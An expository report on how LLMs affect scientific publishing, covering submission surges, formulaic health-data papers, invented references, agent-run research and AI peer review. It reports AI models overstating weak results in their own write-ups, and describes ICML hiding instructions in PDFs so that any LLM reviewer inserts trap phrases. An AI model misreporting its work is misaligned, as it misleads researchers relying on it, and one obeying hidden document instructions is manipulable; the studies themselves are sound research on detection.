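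Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, replied that the distortion is real but too small to explain the whole rise. They used papers from 2023 to identify adopters, then compared those adopters' output in early 2022 and early 2024, which avoids the misleading slow month. Output had risen by 17% or 25%, depending on how strict the detector was, and they found no rise when they ran the same test on years before ChatGPT. The test has no comparison group, so the rise may include general growth in publishing. A second test, which also compared adopters with people who took up LLMs later, gave about 7%, which they regard as a lower bound. A rise of 7% to 25% among adopters therefore seems better supported than 36%, though Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim that LLMs caused it. The estimate applies to the models of 2023 and early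 2024.

Even a 25% rise among some authors, the top of that range, could not produce 42% more submissions at one journal. Either later models had a larger effect, new authors arrived, or people became more willing to send their papers to a top journal.

### What editors lose when polish stops helping

The dispute over productivity doesn't affect the other main finding in the preprint data, that complex writing is a bad sign rather than a good one in LLM-assisted papers. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal for promotional language and two other measures of complexity. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, said in Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026) that AI gives articles a "sheen" that makes them sound better than their arguments are.

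Both studies measure reading ease with the Flesch score, but they found opposite patterns. Among unassisted preprints, harder texts did better, while at Organization Science, editors were 2 to 3 percentage points less likely to reject a paper for each standard deviation increase in reading ease. Reading ease is evidently a poor measure of quality, and its meaning depends on the field and on who is writing. That weakens the claim that AI has made academic prose worse, but it fits the claim that prose has become harder to use as a signal.

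When polished prose stops being a reliable sign of quality, editors lose time even if they still reject every bad paper. Kevin Munger, a political scientist and journal editor, estimates that seeing a paper through review takes an editor about twenty times as long as rejecting it at the desk, a rough figure from experience (*Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, 2026). At a hypothetical journal with 100 submissions, a first look takes the editor one unit of time and a review takes twenty more. If she can reject 60 papers at first look, she spends 900 units. If polished prose makes ten of those bad papers look promising, she sends them to reviewers and spends 1,100. The reviewers reject all ten, so the journal publishes the same papers, but the editor has done 22% more work. She could instead catch the ten by spending three times as long on every first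 look, but that would also bring her total to 1,100 units. These totals don't include the reviewers' time.

Organization Science bore some of this burden. Papers scoring above 30% made up 18% of those that went to review but only 11% of the invitations to revise. The burden would have been greater if editors had not rejected so many at the desk, which may get harder to do. In *Claude Code 32*, the economist Scott Cunningham expects AI-assisted papers to become difficult to reject at the desk because they will be better written, better formatted and more rigorous in their methods. Up to February 2026, heavily AI-written papers were the easiest to reject, but papers in the 15–30% band already fit his prediction. Editors rejected a smaller share of them at the desk than of any other group.

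Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may rely more on an author's reputation or university when they can learn less from a paper's prose. That would hurt the researchers who should benefit most from AI. The team originally estimated that output on arXiv rose by 43% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions and by 24% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, though these estimates share the dating problem. The team also found that adopters cite more books and more recent, less famous work, so LLMs may help people find neglected research.

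At Organization Science, the benefit of AI writing to authors outside English-speaking countries is hard to see. Teams made up entirely of such authors had a desk-rejection rate about 32 percentage points higher than other teams, and AI writing did not narrow the gap. Among papers that reached reviewers, those with more AI writing were rejected more often when they came from other teams, but not when they came from these teams. The editors conclude that AI is not making publication more equal. But they measured success per paper, and AI can help authors even if each paper's chances stay the same, for example by halving the time they need to write in English or by letting them submit papers they otherwise could not have.

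### Schools that count publications

If the pressure to publish drives the use of AI, schools that reward publication counts should show a larger rise. Many business schools judge their staff by their publications in 24 journals, including Organization Science, on a list that the University of Texas at Dallas introduced in 2005. Schools rarely disclose their bonuses, so Gartenberg and colleagues looked for schools whose output in the listed journals had grown unusually fast after 2005. They matched 48 of these with 48 schools that had published about as much before the list existed but had responded less to it.

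After ChatGPT's release, the schools that had responded to the list each sent the journal about 0.1 more papers a month than their matched schools, or just over one a year. None of the difference came from papers with little AI writing. Both groups had access to LLMs, so something about the schools must explain why one group sent more AI-assisted papers. Incentives are a plausible explanation, but schools that were growing or becoming more ambitious could show the same pattern, and the editors call their measure noisy.

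The effect is also small. Across 48 schools, it amounts to about five papers a month, at a journal that received an average of around 120 a month after ChatGPT's release. Roughly 60% of the effect came from the 15–30% band, whose papers did as well with editors as unassisted ones. Pressure to publish seems to have produced more AI-assisted papers, but only some were the weak ones editors complain about. Without schools in mainland China and Hong Kong, the effect falls by a third, and the part due to mostly AI-written papers is too small to distinguish from chance.

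### Reviewers use AI too

By early 2026, over 30% of the journal's reviews showed some AI writing. The editors compared reviews of the same paper, allowing for each reviewer's usual habits, and found that reviews with more AI writing focused more on theory and less on data. These reviews were also much harder to read, but not longer. As a group, reviews scoring above 70% for AI writing covered a narrower range of topics than human-written ones. The editors measured topics by counting words such as "mechanism" and "sample", which doesn't show whether a reviewer's criticisms were correct.

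A shift away from data is worrying, because any hidden problems in a polished paper are most likely to be in its data. The editors found no sign that AI-written reviews changed their decisions, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of several percentage points. They suspect they ignore such reviews and rely on their own judgement or on the other reviewers. If so, an AI-written review does little damage to the decision, but the journal has one fewer useful opinion than it appears to have.

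The journal kept up by recruiting more editors. Deputy editors increased from six to eleven, and active senior editors from about 30 to about 60. This kept the load on each deputy roughly steady and reduced it for senior editors, though some deputies handle more than 250 papers a year. The editors are volunteers, and Gartenberg and colleagues write that "the humans are getting tired." *Fighting Fire with Fire*, a proposal for bringing AI into peer review, argues that a journal near its capacity comes under pressure to accept longer delays or lower its standards. Organization Science avoided that choice by adding editors, which is easier for a prestigious journal than for an obscure one.

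Almost everything the journal has published so far scores below 15%, although recent submissions have had little time to reach print. A strict journal protects its own readers more than the wider literature, because rejected papers can go elsewhere. The editors found that other journals had published about 2% of the 412 rejected papers in the top band, compared with 0.8% of those in the lowest band. That 2% is only about eight papers, none of them in a selective journal, and most rejected papers may still be under review somewhere.

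### Other journals in 2026

Josh Dahl, who runs the submission system ScholarOne, reported that journals using it received 33% more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after growth of 17% the year before. Submissions rose 81% at journals that had received fewer than 15 papers in the earlier quarter, compared with 20% at those that had received more than 1,500. Small journals have the fewest staff to screen papers, so most of the harm could occur there. Some of the difference is regression to the mean, however, because a group of journals chosen for a quiet quarter will usually be busier when measured again.

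Desk rejections on the platform grew by 72% from 2022 to 2025, while decisions of all kinds grew by 43%. Dahl's figures imply that acceptances rose by about 17%. Editors across many fields therefore became more selective as submissions grew, much as editors at Organization Science did, though they accepted more papers overall. It is not known how many of the additional papers were sound.

The education journal Learning, Media and Technology received about 300 manuscripts a year five years ago and 1,300 last year, and expects more than 2,000 this year. Belshaw (2026), in *What we talk about when we talk about LLM-assisted journal articles*, takes these numbers from an editorial by the journal's editors and criticises their response. He argues that almost every remedy the editors propose puts the burden on authors, while universities keep rewarding volume and the publisher is pleased to have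 more to sell. Rules against undisclosed AI use may backfire, since almost half of authors in one survey thought that disclosure counted against them.

Dahl also regards the surge as mainly a problem of incentives and norms. Zhao Bin of Fudan University takes the same view in Huxiu's *AI在科学出版中并非更慢更差更贵* (2026). The article replies to an editorial in which the editor of Science wrote that AI was making scientific publishing slower, worse and more expensive. Zhao argues that "publish or perish" is the root cause and that AI merely made cheating easier. He expects the current errors to fade, as many early problems of the internet did, and wants AI to screen papers first while people judge originality and ethics.

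The pressure to publish is much older than ChatGPT, and there is no sign that it suddenly increased in 2023, so it can't explain the timing by itself. But it can explain why so many researchers used a labour-saving tool to write more papers instead of better ones. Journal editors can't change how universities promote people, but they can change what a submission costs. Gartenberg and colleagues suggest fees that rise with the number of papers an author has under review at once, with allowances for those who have little money. They also want promotion committees to read candidates' papers rather than count them.

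After a meeting of social-science editors, Munger and eight colleagues compared four possible futures for journals in *Peer Review 2027*. Journals could let everyone use AI freely, ban it, allow only editors and reviewers to use it, or let authors use it while people put more effort into evaluation. The group prefers the last option. In his own account of the paper, Munger explains that a ban on authors using AI would be unstable because each author gains by breaking it and nobody can reliably prove the violation. Bans on plagiarism work better because an editor can point to the copied text. If authors produce much more, the group's plan will need many more hours of human reviewing, so Munger wants journals to give reviewing more prestige and perhaps charge for submissions or limit them.

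Those extra hours may be hard to find. In December 2026 Munger wrote that in two months three reputable journals had asked him to review papers he judged to be largely or substantially AI-written. All three required authors to disclose AI use, but none would act when he reported that the disclosures were missing or incomplete. He wants editors to reject such papers for bad writing before sending them to reviewers, without having to prove that AI wrote them. He says he is now much less likely to review for journals that don't do this.

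## Research papers that look sound and are not

Editors at Organization Science rejected most of the papers that were heavily AI-written before any reviewer saw them. Other unsound papers are harder to catch. Some present chance patterns in real health data as findings, some cite sources that don't exist, and some report research that AI agents ran and wrote up. A program can find an invented reference in moments, but experts can need months to judge what a group of agents has produced.

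### One disease, one survey, one model

The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines about 10,000 people every two years. Anyone can download the results, and the 2021–2023 release has more than 700 variables. Many good studies have used them, but they also make it easy to write papers to a formula. An author picks one disease, such as depression, and one possible predictor, such as vitamin D in the blood, then fits a standard model that adjusts for age, sex and smoking, and reports that the two are associated. Free software downloads the data, and an LLM can write the text. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* points out that real data from a respected survey give such a paper instant credibility. But the paper lacks a hypothesis, because a group can correlate every variable with every other and write up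 whatever looks significant.

Testing many relationships produces many chance findings. By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than 5% of the time. With 700 variables there are about 245,000 possible pairs, so testing them all would produce about 12,000 significant results even if none of the variables were related. A researcher can also try different years or age groups. Ten independent tests of a relationship that doesn't exist have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result, though the chance is lower for tests on overlapping years, which aren't independent. Each paper's calculations can be correct, but its findings may still be misleading because of tests that nobody reported, and a referee who has only the manuscript can't see those.

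Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched for NHANES papers that link a single predictor to a health condition. They found 341 in 147 journals. Journals published an average of 4 a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to October 9. One research group sent two papers on the same measure of body shape to two journals at the same time, and both journals accepted. One paper linked the measure to hardened arteries and the other linked it to poor cognition.

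Depression was the most studied condition, with 28 papers, each on a different predictor or a different subset of the data. None adjusted for the other 27 tests, so Suchak and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which ranks the results from strongest to weakest and sets stricter thresholds when there are more tests. With 28 tests, the 13th-strongest result needs a p-value (the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong) of about 0.006 or less, instead of 0.05. Only 13 of the 28 results passed.

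The correction, which 13 of the 28 findings passed, doesn't establish which findings are true. Twelve of the 28 p-values were below 0.001. If chance had produced all the significant results, only about one in fifty would be that small, so many of these associations would probably turn up again in new data. But depressed people differ from others in income, diet, sleep and much else, and studying one predictor at a time does little to show which difference matters. The correction may also be too lenient, because it counts only the tests that led to papers. If researchers ran hundreds more and dropped them, fewer than 13 findings would pass.

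Suchak and colleagues also compared the years that authors analysed with the years for which data were available. Of 14 papers on an index of inflammation, ten used only part of the data. Two papers linked the index to diabetes. One used data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, though the survey had diabetes data from 1999 to 2020. Some authors may have had good reasons for their choice of years, but they didn't give them.

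The template is easy to recognise, since the title often names the predictor, the disease and the survey. Showing that a particular result is unreliable takes much longer. A referee has to find the related papers, look up when the survey collected each variable, and redo the statistics. Even then she has to guess how many tests the author ran.

### Nine datasets and 11,577 extra papers

NHANES is one of many open sources of health data. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) counted the papers that mentioned each of 36 such datasets. They fitted a forecasting model to the counts from 2014 to 2022 and extended it to 2025. The counts for nine datasets rose above the forecast range. Together, these nine appeared in 7,655 papers in 2022 and 23,005 in 2025. The forecast for 2025 was about 11,400, which leaves an excess of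 11,577 papers, about half of that year's total. Genomics papers, the team's comparison group, grew by a factor of only 1.4.

The titles also became more alike. The number of papers using CDC WONDER, a US government database, grew 17-fold, and the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20% to 69%. Most used the same software and the same sequence of steps. The number of papers using the US Food and Drug Administration's reports of suspected side effects grew more than fivefold, and the team's most direct concern about public safety is with these papers. People file the reports voluntarily, so they can't show how common a side effect is or whether the drug caused it. Researchers following a formula can still get a statistically significant result from them, which may frighten patients off a useful drug or make a dangerous one look safe.

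Spick and colleagues counted papers without reading them all, and they didn't test them for AI writing. Some of the growth has innocent causes, such as the new data that UK Biobank, a large British health study, has released over time. The 11,577 are therefore papers beyond the number predicted, and an unknown share of them are wrong. The timing also points to something besides LLMs. NHANES papers broke with their trend in 2023, the side-effect papers did so in 2024, and CDC WONDER papers sped up most in 2025. If LLMs had just made every researcher faster, we would expect papers using each dataset to surge at about the same time. The staggered increases look more like people finding a formula that works and applying it to one dataset after another.

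### Who writes them

A surge of near-identical papers suggests a paper mill, but Spick and colleagues say they cannot distinguish a mill from many individuals using the same tools. Peter Degen and colleagues tried to tell the two apart for papers based on one source, the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), which estimates the health lost to each disease around the world. They became suspicious when GBD papers by authors in China suddenly began citing one of their own papers, on a statistical method. For *Paper mill or paper mine?*, they checked the full text of 713 GBD papers to see which version of the statistics program R each used, whether the authors shared their code and whether they declared any use of AI. They also compared the figures in 180 papers.

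Degen's team concluded that no single paper mill was responsible. Many of the papers seemed to come from independent authors with shared resources. One possible resource is software from a company in Guangzhou that combines AI writing tools with ready-made analyses for particular health databases. More than 99% of the authors had not published their code, so the team couldn't establish who had used it. If the team is right, looking for sold authorships or suspicious networks of co-authors will miss many of these papers, because their authors are real people who ran a real analysis.

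GBD papers can also be empty for a reason that no statistical correction would reveal. *Headache disorders and the Global Burden of Disease study* (Husøy, Adarmouch and colleagues, 2026) explains that the GBD calculates its headache figures by multiplying the share of people who have the disorder by the share of time they spend in pain and by a weight for how bad the pain is. The weight for migraine is 0.441, on a scale where 0 is full health and 1 is as bad as death. Large parts of the world have no reliable surveys of headache, so a model fills the gaps from neighbouring regions and earlier years. The GBD varies the share of time in pain by age and sex, but not by country or year.

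Suppose an author downloads 30 years of Global Burden of Disease (GBD) migraine estimates for a country without headache surveys and reports the trend. Apart from changes in the population, the trend comes from the model that filled in the missing survey data. The paper's tables and forecasts will look just like those for a country with good data. A referee will notice the problem only if they know where the GBD's numbers come from, and few referees outside the speciality will know this.

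### Refusing the whole category

Some journals now rule out whole categories of such papers instead of judging each one. *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026) reports that the publishers PLOS and Frontiers no longer consider studies based on NHANES alone. Frontiers had published 22% of the papers that Suchak and colleagues found. The *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* treat a paper that merely rearranges GBD figures as a duplicate of the GBD's own publication. The journal will still consider a paper that tests a new hypothesis or uses a better method.

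Editors can apply a rule about the data source in seconds, but they will turn away careful researchers who have a good question and no other data. A rule against duplicates is fairer but slower, because somebody has to decide whether the question is new. Spick and colleagues suggest that journals could treat any simple association in an open dataset as already available online, and so not worth a paper. They also want some data providers to approve users or have them register their analyses in advance. Registration would address the actual fault, because readers could see how many tests an author had planned. Geneticists reduced a similar flood of chance findings with much stricter statistical thresholds, registered plans and pooled data. Their data also became more open at the same time, but Spick and colleagues doubt that openness will help now that software can search a dataset for associations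 automatically.

### References to papers that do not exist

An LLM can easily imitate a reference, which consists of a few surnames, a title on the right subject, a journal and a year. The result can look perfect even when no such paper exists.

Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in health care at Columbia University, told a Chinese newspaper in an interview on Huxiu that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. He knew that chatbots invent references and checked them all through several rounds of revision. The journal's editor still questioned one, which turned out to be a nonexistent paper that the chatbot had added.

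Topaz and his colleagues then checked the references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text articles, and published the results in The Lancet in May 2026. They found about 4 invented references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 per 10,000 in early 2026. Review articles, which summarise other people's research, had higher rates. Publishers had not corrected or retracted 98.4% of the affected papers.

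Invented references are still rare. Even if each of the 56.9 per 10,000 papers were in a different paper, only about one paper in 175 would contain one. The team checked more than 97 million references, or about 39 per paper, so at that ratio roughly one reference in 7,000 was invented. The rate may differ outside biomedicine. The estimate that authors will post thousands of arXiv papers a year with invented references implies a rate of about half a per cent of papers or more, which is at least as high as in biomedicine.

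Invented references are hard to count because they are rare. At the 2023 rate, 2.5 million papers would contain about 1,000 of them. A program that wrongly flagged one genuine reference in 10,000 would raise about 9,700 false alarms, mostly because of misspellings, shortened titles and similar variations. Topaz's team therefore used several rounds of checks, including one by an LLM, and had independent people verify a sample of the output. He puts the final accuracy at 91%. That error rate matters little compared with a more than twelvefold rise, unless the errors also became much more common over time.

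The check is much easier for a single paper. A program looks up each reference, and a person examines the few it can't find. Topaz wants journals to do this before peer review. Fabricated references are the easiest to find of all the faults described here, so it is odd that so many of these papers passed. Reviewers apparently don't look up references, and most journals had no program to do it.

If a cited source doesn't exist, the passage citing it has no support from that source, but this is weaker evidence about the rest of the paper. arXiv, which bans authors for a year over unchecked AI output, infers from an invented reference that nothing in the paper can be trusted. Topaz had checked his text but would have looked as if he hadn't. In a laboratory study, the measurements may be fine even if the introduction cites a source that doesn't exist. The same fault is much more serious in a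 review article, where the references are the evidence. Real references don't prove much either, since the NHANES papers can cite only real articles and still report noise.

### Research that AI agents carry out

AI agents, which are LLMs that run in a loop with tools to search, write code and act on the results, can now do a whole research project and write the paper. *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026), a blog post on AI and scholarly publishing, quotes Raphael Wimmer of the University of Regensburg, who needed 54 seconds with OpenAI's tool Prism to write up an experiment he had never performed. The post also cites an analysis by Pangram's makers of about 19,000 papers submitted to ICLR. About 9% of the papers were more than half AI-written, and several hundred appeared to be entirely AI-written. These figures don't show how many of the papers were unsound.

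*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested whether agents can do the research behind a paper. The agents were given two questions that human researchers had worked on but not published, so they couldn't copy the answers. They did all the engineering themselves, but those researchers judged the results and rejected both. Two failures are too few to estimate a failure rate, since agents that succeed half the time would fail both tests a quarter of the time. The researchers may also have been strict with rivals to their own work. But they were unusually well placed to find flaws because they had already spent months on the same questions, which is rarely true of journal referees.

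In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, asked models to invent a method for training AI that was as good as a recent human one. Each model could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the human method. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of its gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but both overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

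Epoch AI could see the exaggeration because it had the human result to compare with. A reader with only the write-up would have to rerun the experiments, at a similar price, to find out how weak the method was. An accurate description of the modest result would have let other researchers drop that line of work, but the inflated one may lead them to pursue it.

Agents have done better in theoretical work. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of ordinary coding agents a short description of a topic or field and access to papers and computing tools, and told them to make correct, useful progress without stopping. They supplied no scientific ideas, and had a fresh agent review each result. Within weeks, the agents produced notes, paper drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The two researchers have found no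 major error in the part they have checked, and a proof-checking program has confirmed some of the results. They do not claim that the rest is correct or new, and estimate that a full review would take them months.

Some of those results came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that reached 15% in Epoch AI's test. The tasks may explain the difference. Agents free to explore a whole field can keep the problems they solve and leave the others, while Epoch AI fixed the goal in advance. Checking a proof also doesn't require repeating the search that led to it, but checking a claim about a training method requires someone to rerun the experiments.

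Gusev and Bernal Neira conclude from their success that agents can strain peer review. Journals assume that authors have checked their work before a referee sees it, but when agents produce more than their owner can read, nobody has done that first check. Because much of the output may be correct, somebody has to review it, which takes up more checking capacity than nonsense that everyone could ignore.

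### Before and after ChatGPT

Paper mills and weak studies are much older than LLMs. *In the early 2000s about one in a hundred published cancer research* (Lagidze, 2026) reports that the share of cancer papers with signs of a paper mill rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to nearly one in six by 2022. ChatGPT came too late to have caused the rise. The share of papers that actually came from mills is less certain. *AI flags 250,000 cancer studies as scientists warn of fake research surge* (Lacsina) describes an AI screening tool that has flagged a quarter of a million studies for such signs, but some honest authors also write formulaic papers, and a flag can't distinguish their work from a mill's.

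The number of NHANES papers also began to multiply before many people had used ChatGPT. Suchak and colleagues' totals imply that about 11 appeared in 2021, 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and, if the pace of early 2024 held to the end of the year, about 245 in 2024. The count therefore roughly tripled each year. LLMs may have helped to sustain growth that would otherwise have slowed, but these counts show no sudden jump when LLMs arrived.

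| What researchers counted | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer papers with signs of a paper mill (Lagidze) | about 1% in the early 2000s | nearly 17% in 2022 |
| Single-predictor NHANES papers (Suchak and colleagues) | 33 in 2022 | 190 in 2024, to October 9 |
| Papers using nine health datasets (Spick and colleagues) | 7,655 in 2022 | 23,005 in 2025 |
| Invented references per 10,000 biomedical papers (Topaz's team) | about 4 in 2023 | 56.9 in early 2026 |

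The evidence that LLMs are to blame is strongest for invented references. People have always made citation mistakes, but an author who wants to mislead gains little by citing a paper that anyone can discover does not exist, and LLMs are known to invent references by accident. For the health studies, open data, free software and university rewards for publishing were already in place, and LLMs removed one of the last slow steps, writing the paper.

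### Have such papers misled anyone?

There is evidence that unsound or suspect papers reach decision-makers, but most of it concerns older kinds of fraud. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers with at least one author from the "Pharmakon Neuroscience Network". The network was a scheme for selling authorship, and its papers began to appear in 2019. Patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cite them. However, a citation may be one of hundreds in a guideline, and removing it might change nothing. A paper whose authorship was sold can also contain a true result.

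A systematic review, which gathers every study on a question, is more exposed because it may combine the numbers from all of them. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* reviewed 608 articles on treatments for early brain injury after a type of bleeding around the brain, and judged 243 of them (40%) to be problematic. The reviewers caught the problem by inspecting the images in hundreds of articles. A team that took the articles at face value would have based its conclusions on them. The reviewers also found 36 problematic articles outside the review that shared images with those inside it, and journals had retracted only 10 of these.

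There is little evidence that papers written with LLMs have led to later harm. None of the studies above traces a mistaken treatment or policy to an AI-assisted health paper or an invented reference. But most such papers are only a year or two old, and guidelines take time to write, so the lack of cases is only weakly reassuring. Spick and colleagues expect the damage to come from the sheer number of papers. A single paper on a blood marker and depression is unlikely to mislead a doctor, but thousands of them bury the real findings, and LLMs trained on the medical literature may repeat the false ones to patients.

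## Peer review done by AI

No program can certify that a health study or an agent's experiment is sound, so someone has to read it. Journals and conferences are short of competent reviewers, and an LLM can review a paper in minutes for less than a dollar. Several large machine-learning conferences have therefore tried LLMs in peer review, and many of their reviewers were already using them on their own. Whether this increases the capacity to check research depends partly on how well people reviewed papers before.

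### How far human reviewers agree

In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same tenth of the submissions, without telling the reviewers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* that the committees disagreed on 203 of the 882 papers compared, or 23%. Both committees accepted 99 of the remaining papers, and neither accepted the other 580. Committees that picked the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35%. In a similar experiment in 2014, when NeurIPS received less than a fifth as many papers, the committees disagreed on 26%, so growth had not obviously made the decisions more arbitrary.

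Few of these disagreements arose because one committee spotted a serious error that the other had missed. NeurIPS accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless it had a fatal flaw, and the organisers rejected only four of the 203 for that reason. In two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. Mostly they disagreed about whether a paper was good enough. If near misses count as agreement, the rate of disagreement falls to 16%. One committee chose 29 papers to highlight and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. None of these figures includes errors that both committees missed.

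An AI reviewer's report of a specific error is easier to check than its judgement of a paper's worth. If it reports a wrong sign in an equation, anyone who knows the field can check the equation. A judgement that a paper is unoriginal or unimportant can't be checked against a single passage, and experts themselves agree only loosely on such judgements.

### AI-written reviews at ICLR and ICML

ICLR publishes all its reviews, so outsiders can run a detector on them. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) ran a newer version of Pangram on the reviews for the 2026 conference. This version sorts texts into five classes, from fully human to fully AI-generated. It classed 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. As a control, Emi ran it on ICLR's 2022 reviews, which people wrote before ChatGPT existed, and it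 classed none as fully AI-generated. The company Pangram sells the detector and has an interest in the result. But even if the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human reviews, that would explain fewer than 800 of the 15,899.

It is harder to tell whether these reviewers also let an LLM judge the papers for them. The detector might well flag a review by someone who had read the paper carefully and asked an LLM to write up her notes. Emi thinks many reviewers did more than that, because AI-written reviews gave higher scores. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports average scores of about 4.4 for fully AI-generated reviews and 4.1 for human ones. Emi argues that the averages should be the same if the LLMs had only reworded people's opinions. The difference is suggestive, but reviewers who use LLMs may simply be more lenient, and the averages don't compare reviews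 of the same paper.

ICLR's policy already required reviewers to disclose any use of an LLM and held them responsible for whatever it wrote. In November 2025 the organisers warned that people who posted very poor reviews could have their own papers rejected. They then ran two detectors on every review and emailed the area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviewing of each paper, about the reviews that both detectors classed as entirely AI-generated. ICLR later explained that area chairs were to treat this as one sign of low quality among others, since an LLM may have helped write up a reasonable judgement. This approach protects honest reviewers from a detector's mistakes, but it left the area chairs to work out which of the flagged reviews had merit.

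ICML, another large machine-learning conference, allowed some reviewers for 2026 to use LLMs to understand papers and polish their text, but ICML's *LLM Policy* barred them from delegating "judgement and critique". The other reviewers had agreed not to use LLMs at all. To detect LLM-written reviews, the organisers added an instruction to each paper's PDF, invisible to human readers, telling any LLM to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance.

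*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML used a trap to catch 506 reviewers who had used LLMs after promising not to, in a total of 795 reviews. Many were reviewing in return for having a paper considered, and ICML rejected 497 of their submissions. The 795 reviews were about 1% of the total, which doesn't contradict the 21% at ICLR, because ICML acted only against people who had made the promise, and the trap worked best on those who gave the LLM the file and pasted in its output. Reviewers could also have read about the trap, which was public knowledge for most of the review period. The organisers make no judgement about the quality of the reviews they removed.

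### Fabricated papers and AI referees

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI reviewers working without humans would accept fabricated papers. They had GPT-5 write machine-learning papers about experiments that had never taken place, and gave the papers to a panel of three OpenAI models. They used 200 real ICLR submissions to set the pass mark, so that the panel would accept roughly the same share as the conference had, about 32%. The panel accepted between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers, depending on how GPT-5 had presented them, so a fabricated paper was at least as likely to pass as a typical real submission. With a slightly lower pass mark, the highest rate was 82%.

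At least one of the three models flagged integrity concerns in 31% to 52% of the papers, again depending on the presentation. But even o3, which flagged the most papers, gave accepting scores to between 26% and 52% of those it had flagged. When the researchers told the models to look for fabrication as part of the review, the share of papers with a warning rose from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted also rose, from 28% to 44%.

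Jiang and colleagues recommend that conferences require a senior person to approve any paper that an AI reviewer has flagged, but many of these flags would be false alarms. In a test with equal numbers of real and fabricated papers, o3 flagged 82% of the fabricated papers and 45% of the real ones, and the other two models did no better than guessing. At those rates, if a conference received 1,000 submissions and 5% were fabricated, o3 would flag about 41 fabricated papers and 427 real ones. Only about one flag in eleven would be correct, and senior people would have to check almost half of all submissions.

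All three reviewing models are old by now, and they saw each paper once, without being able to search the literature or run code. The experiment also had no human reviewers for comparison. A human referee who has only the manuscript can't see whether a reported experiment took place either, and some of these papers might have fooled people just as often. Newer models may well be harder to fool, but they still can't tell real measurements from consistent invented ones by reading the text alone. To do that, any reviewer, human or AI, needs the data, the code or a repeat of the experiment.

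### Choosing between research proposals

There is less sign that better models have learned to judge the worth of research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two LLM-written proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers in the field would prefer. The researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. The test used 92 pairs of proposals whose scores were at least two points apart and about which the researchers felt confident. Claude Fable 5, the best of the models, agreed with the researchers on 60% of these pairs, compared with the paper's estimate of 77% for other experienced researchers.

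With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% 95% of the time, so even Fable 5's result could be luck. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance, and Baig and colleagues warn that the test has too few pairs to rank the models confidently. But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so general ability doesn't seem to be enough for this skill.

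There are also reasons to doubt the human figure. The researchers' estimated agreement was only 53% before they talked to each other. Discussion and a filter for confidence raised it to 68%, and it reached 77% once Baig and colleagues had kept only pairs with a wide gap in scores. Selecting pairs that people agree about is bound to make the test easier for people. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* also calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 had done very little thinking and couldn't search the web. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, and Baig and colleagues expect that future models could close the gap. The test also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which project would turn out better.

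TASTE covers proposals in one field, and a finished paper gives a reviewer much more information. Still, judging proposals is a fair test of the parts of reviewing other than finding mistakes. A conference that let models like these choose its papers would have little reason to expect their choices to match its experts'.

### Trials at ICLR, AAAI and ICML

The trials that worked best gave AI a narrower task. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at ICLR 2025 in which an LLM commented on the reviews instead of the papers. Reviewers received requests to make vague criticisms specific, pointers to passages that might answer their questions, and objections to rude remarks. Only the reviewer and the organisers could see the comments. About half of the 44,831 reviews were randomly selected for feedback, which cost around 50 cents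 a review.

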